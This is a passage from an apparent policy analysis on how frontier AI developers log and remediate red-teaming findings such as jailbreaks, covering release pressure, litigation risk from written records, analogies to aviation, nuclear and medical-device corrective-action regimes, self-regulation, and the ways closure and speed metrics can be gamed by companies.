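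Separate deadlines don't remove the pressure to ship. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews about red teaming in practice, found that companies often test after development is essentially complete. A finding that casts doubt on the basic design then means expensive rework and a late product, so people resist it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a company that delays a release until it has fixed gaps in its compliance with its own framework. The delay gives the company a reason to fix the gaps, but also to settle for an inadequate fix. A company may be tempted to settle for a temporary filter too, because once the model has shipped, nobody is in a hurry to finish the permanent fix. The developer could limit this by giving the filter an expiry date and testing it before release as strictly as a permanent fix.

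### Records in court

A plaintiff suing a developer for negligence generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If an attacker used a jailbreak in June that the company had logged in March, the log entry would be excellent evidence that the company foresaw the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that creating a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less down, and a company might prefer not to acknowledge an outsider's report.

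Developers care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI withdrew some of its support after public criticism.

In aviation, US law bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't use those reports to punish them unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. These protections encourage people to speak up, but they don't cover an airline's ordinary maintenance log.

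The nuclear industry relies more on its liability system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes rules that direct claims to plant operators, cap what they owe, and require insurance or a government guarantee. After a major accident in the United States, operators can also lose the right to argue that they weren't negligent, so plaintiffs would have less need for a damning condition report. NRC inspectors can read these reports and often describe them in public.

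Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand CAPA files from drug and device makers, which have no general protection for them. Under FDA rules, though, a device maker's report of an injury isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused it. In 2024, Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle US injury and monitoring claims over its breathing machines, without admitting liability. Device makers keep CAPA files despite the legal risk because the law requires them to.

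Under a US rule of evidence that applies to all companies, courts generally can't admit a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, so fixing a jailbreak after an attack shouldn't count against the developer. But the rule wouldn't exclude the finding that the developer recorded before the attack.

Not keeping a log is risky for the developer too. Its test transcripts and staff messages could still show that it knew about a danger, and a jury may think worse of a company that knew and didn't track the problem. A log showing that the company restricted access within a day and tested a fix within a week may be its best defense.

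That argument doesn't help with accepted findings. A form on which an executive agrees to leave a weakness in place for 60 days is very useful for safety, but it would be very damaging evidence in court if someone got hurt on day 40. Without legal protection for such forms or a duty to keep them, some developers will probably make these decisions orally.

### A program without a regulator

Nuclear plants and drug makers keep corrective action records partly because inspectors can demand them and penalize companies for bad ones. An AI developer that adopted a similar program voluntarily could skip an inconvenient review without anyone outside the company knowing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that red teaming is only "performative" without a process for acting on findings, but a program with forms and no consequences could be performative too.

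*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, also warns that companies may follow set safety procedures only superficially. It proposes governance that rewards developers for dealing with new risks as they appear.

The nuclear industry offers partial evidence that companies can police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect its members. It keeps its ratings private, but a poor one can raise a plant's insurance costs. Owners have a strong reason to take part, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But the institute has always worked alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down, so its record doesn't show that peer pressure would be enough without a regulator.

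Insurers could apply some of the same pressure to AI. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed that financial institutions classify AI incidents by several features, including the "corrective action and reassessment outcome". An insurer with that information could charge more to a company whose fixes keep failing. It would have much less reason to care about harms that its policies exclude, which may include the largest ones.

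A regulator doesn't guarantee a serious program either. In *Organization Matters*, red teams with regulatory duties often did only the minimum outside authorities required, such as testing against lists of sensitive keywords. The FDA has cited companies for CAPA problems for decades, even though they all knew inspectors would check. The power to inspect is still useful, because a company can't quietly abandon a program that someone has the right to examine.

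Until a regulator has that right, a large developer can make its program harder to abandon by promising it in its published framework, which California can enforce. This works only for companies willing to make the promise, and they are probably not the ones that need it most. A company that fears penalties also has a reason to promise very little.

### Closure targets

Managers like to count closed findings because the number is simple and usually goes up. Suppose a team has 100 open findings and 60 working days this quarter. Ninety are easy and take half a day each, and ten are dangerous and take ten days each. If the target is to close 90 percent, the team can finish every easy finding in 45 days and report success without closing any of the dangerous ones. If it spends the quarter on the dangerous findings instead, it closes six and misses the target.

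Targets for speed have a similar flaw. If a developer closes nine findings in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days, its average time to closure is still ten days, because the average includes only closed findings. Closing the tenth would make the average worse, raising it to 39 days.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, coordinate fixes and publish how long each developer takes. Publishing those times would put useful pressure on companies that ignore reports, but it would also reward a quick patch that blocks one prompt over a slow one that blocks the whole method. Having the clearinghouse grade the reports is a partial safeguard, because a developer couldn't improve its figures by calling its findings minor.

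Targets can also discourage people from reporting. A manager whose bonus depends on having few open findings won't welcome a red-teamer who files five new ones in the last week of the quarter. Reporting to governments raises a related worry. The April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how to tie incident reports to corrective action "without overwhelming regulators or discouraging reporting". Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposed federal database with mandatory reports for grave events and voluntary ones for near misses. Reporting would be voluntary for most test findings under that plan, so a company that expected trouble from reporting them could stay silent.

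A developer can avoid the worst of this by setting no target for the number of findings or closures. It can set deadlines for interim protection, which users need first, and report the age of the oldest serious findings separately. It can also track how many closed findings later reopen, which would expose a team that closes them too easily. But a team that never retests its fixes will have a reopening rate of zero, so the rate is useful only if people outside the team choose which closed findings to retest.
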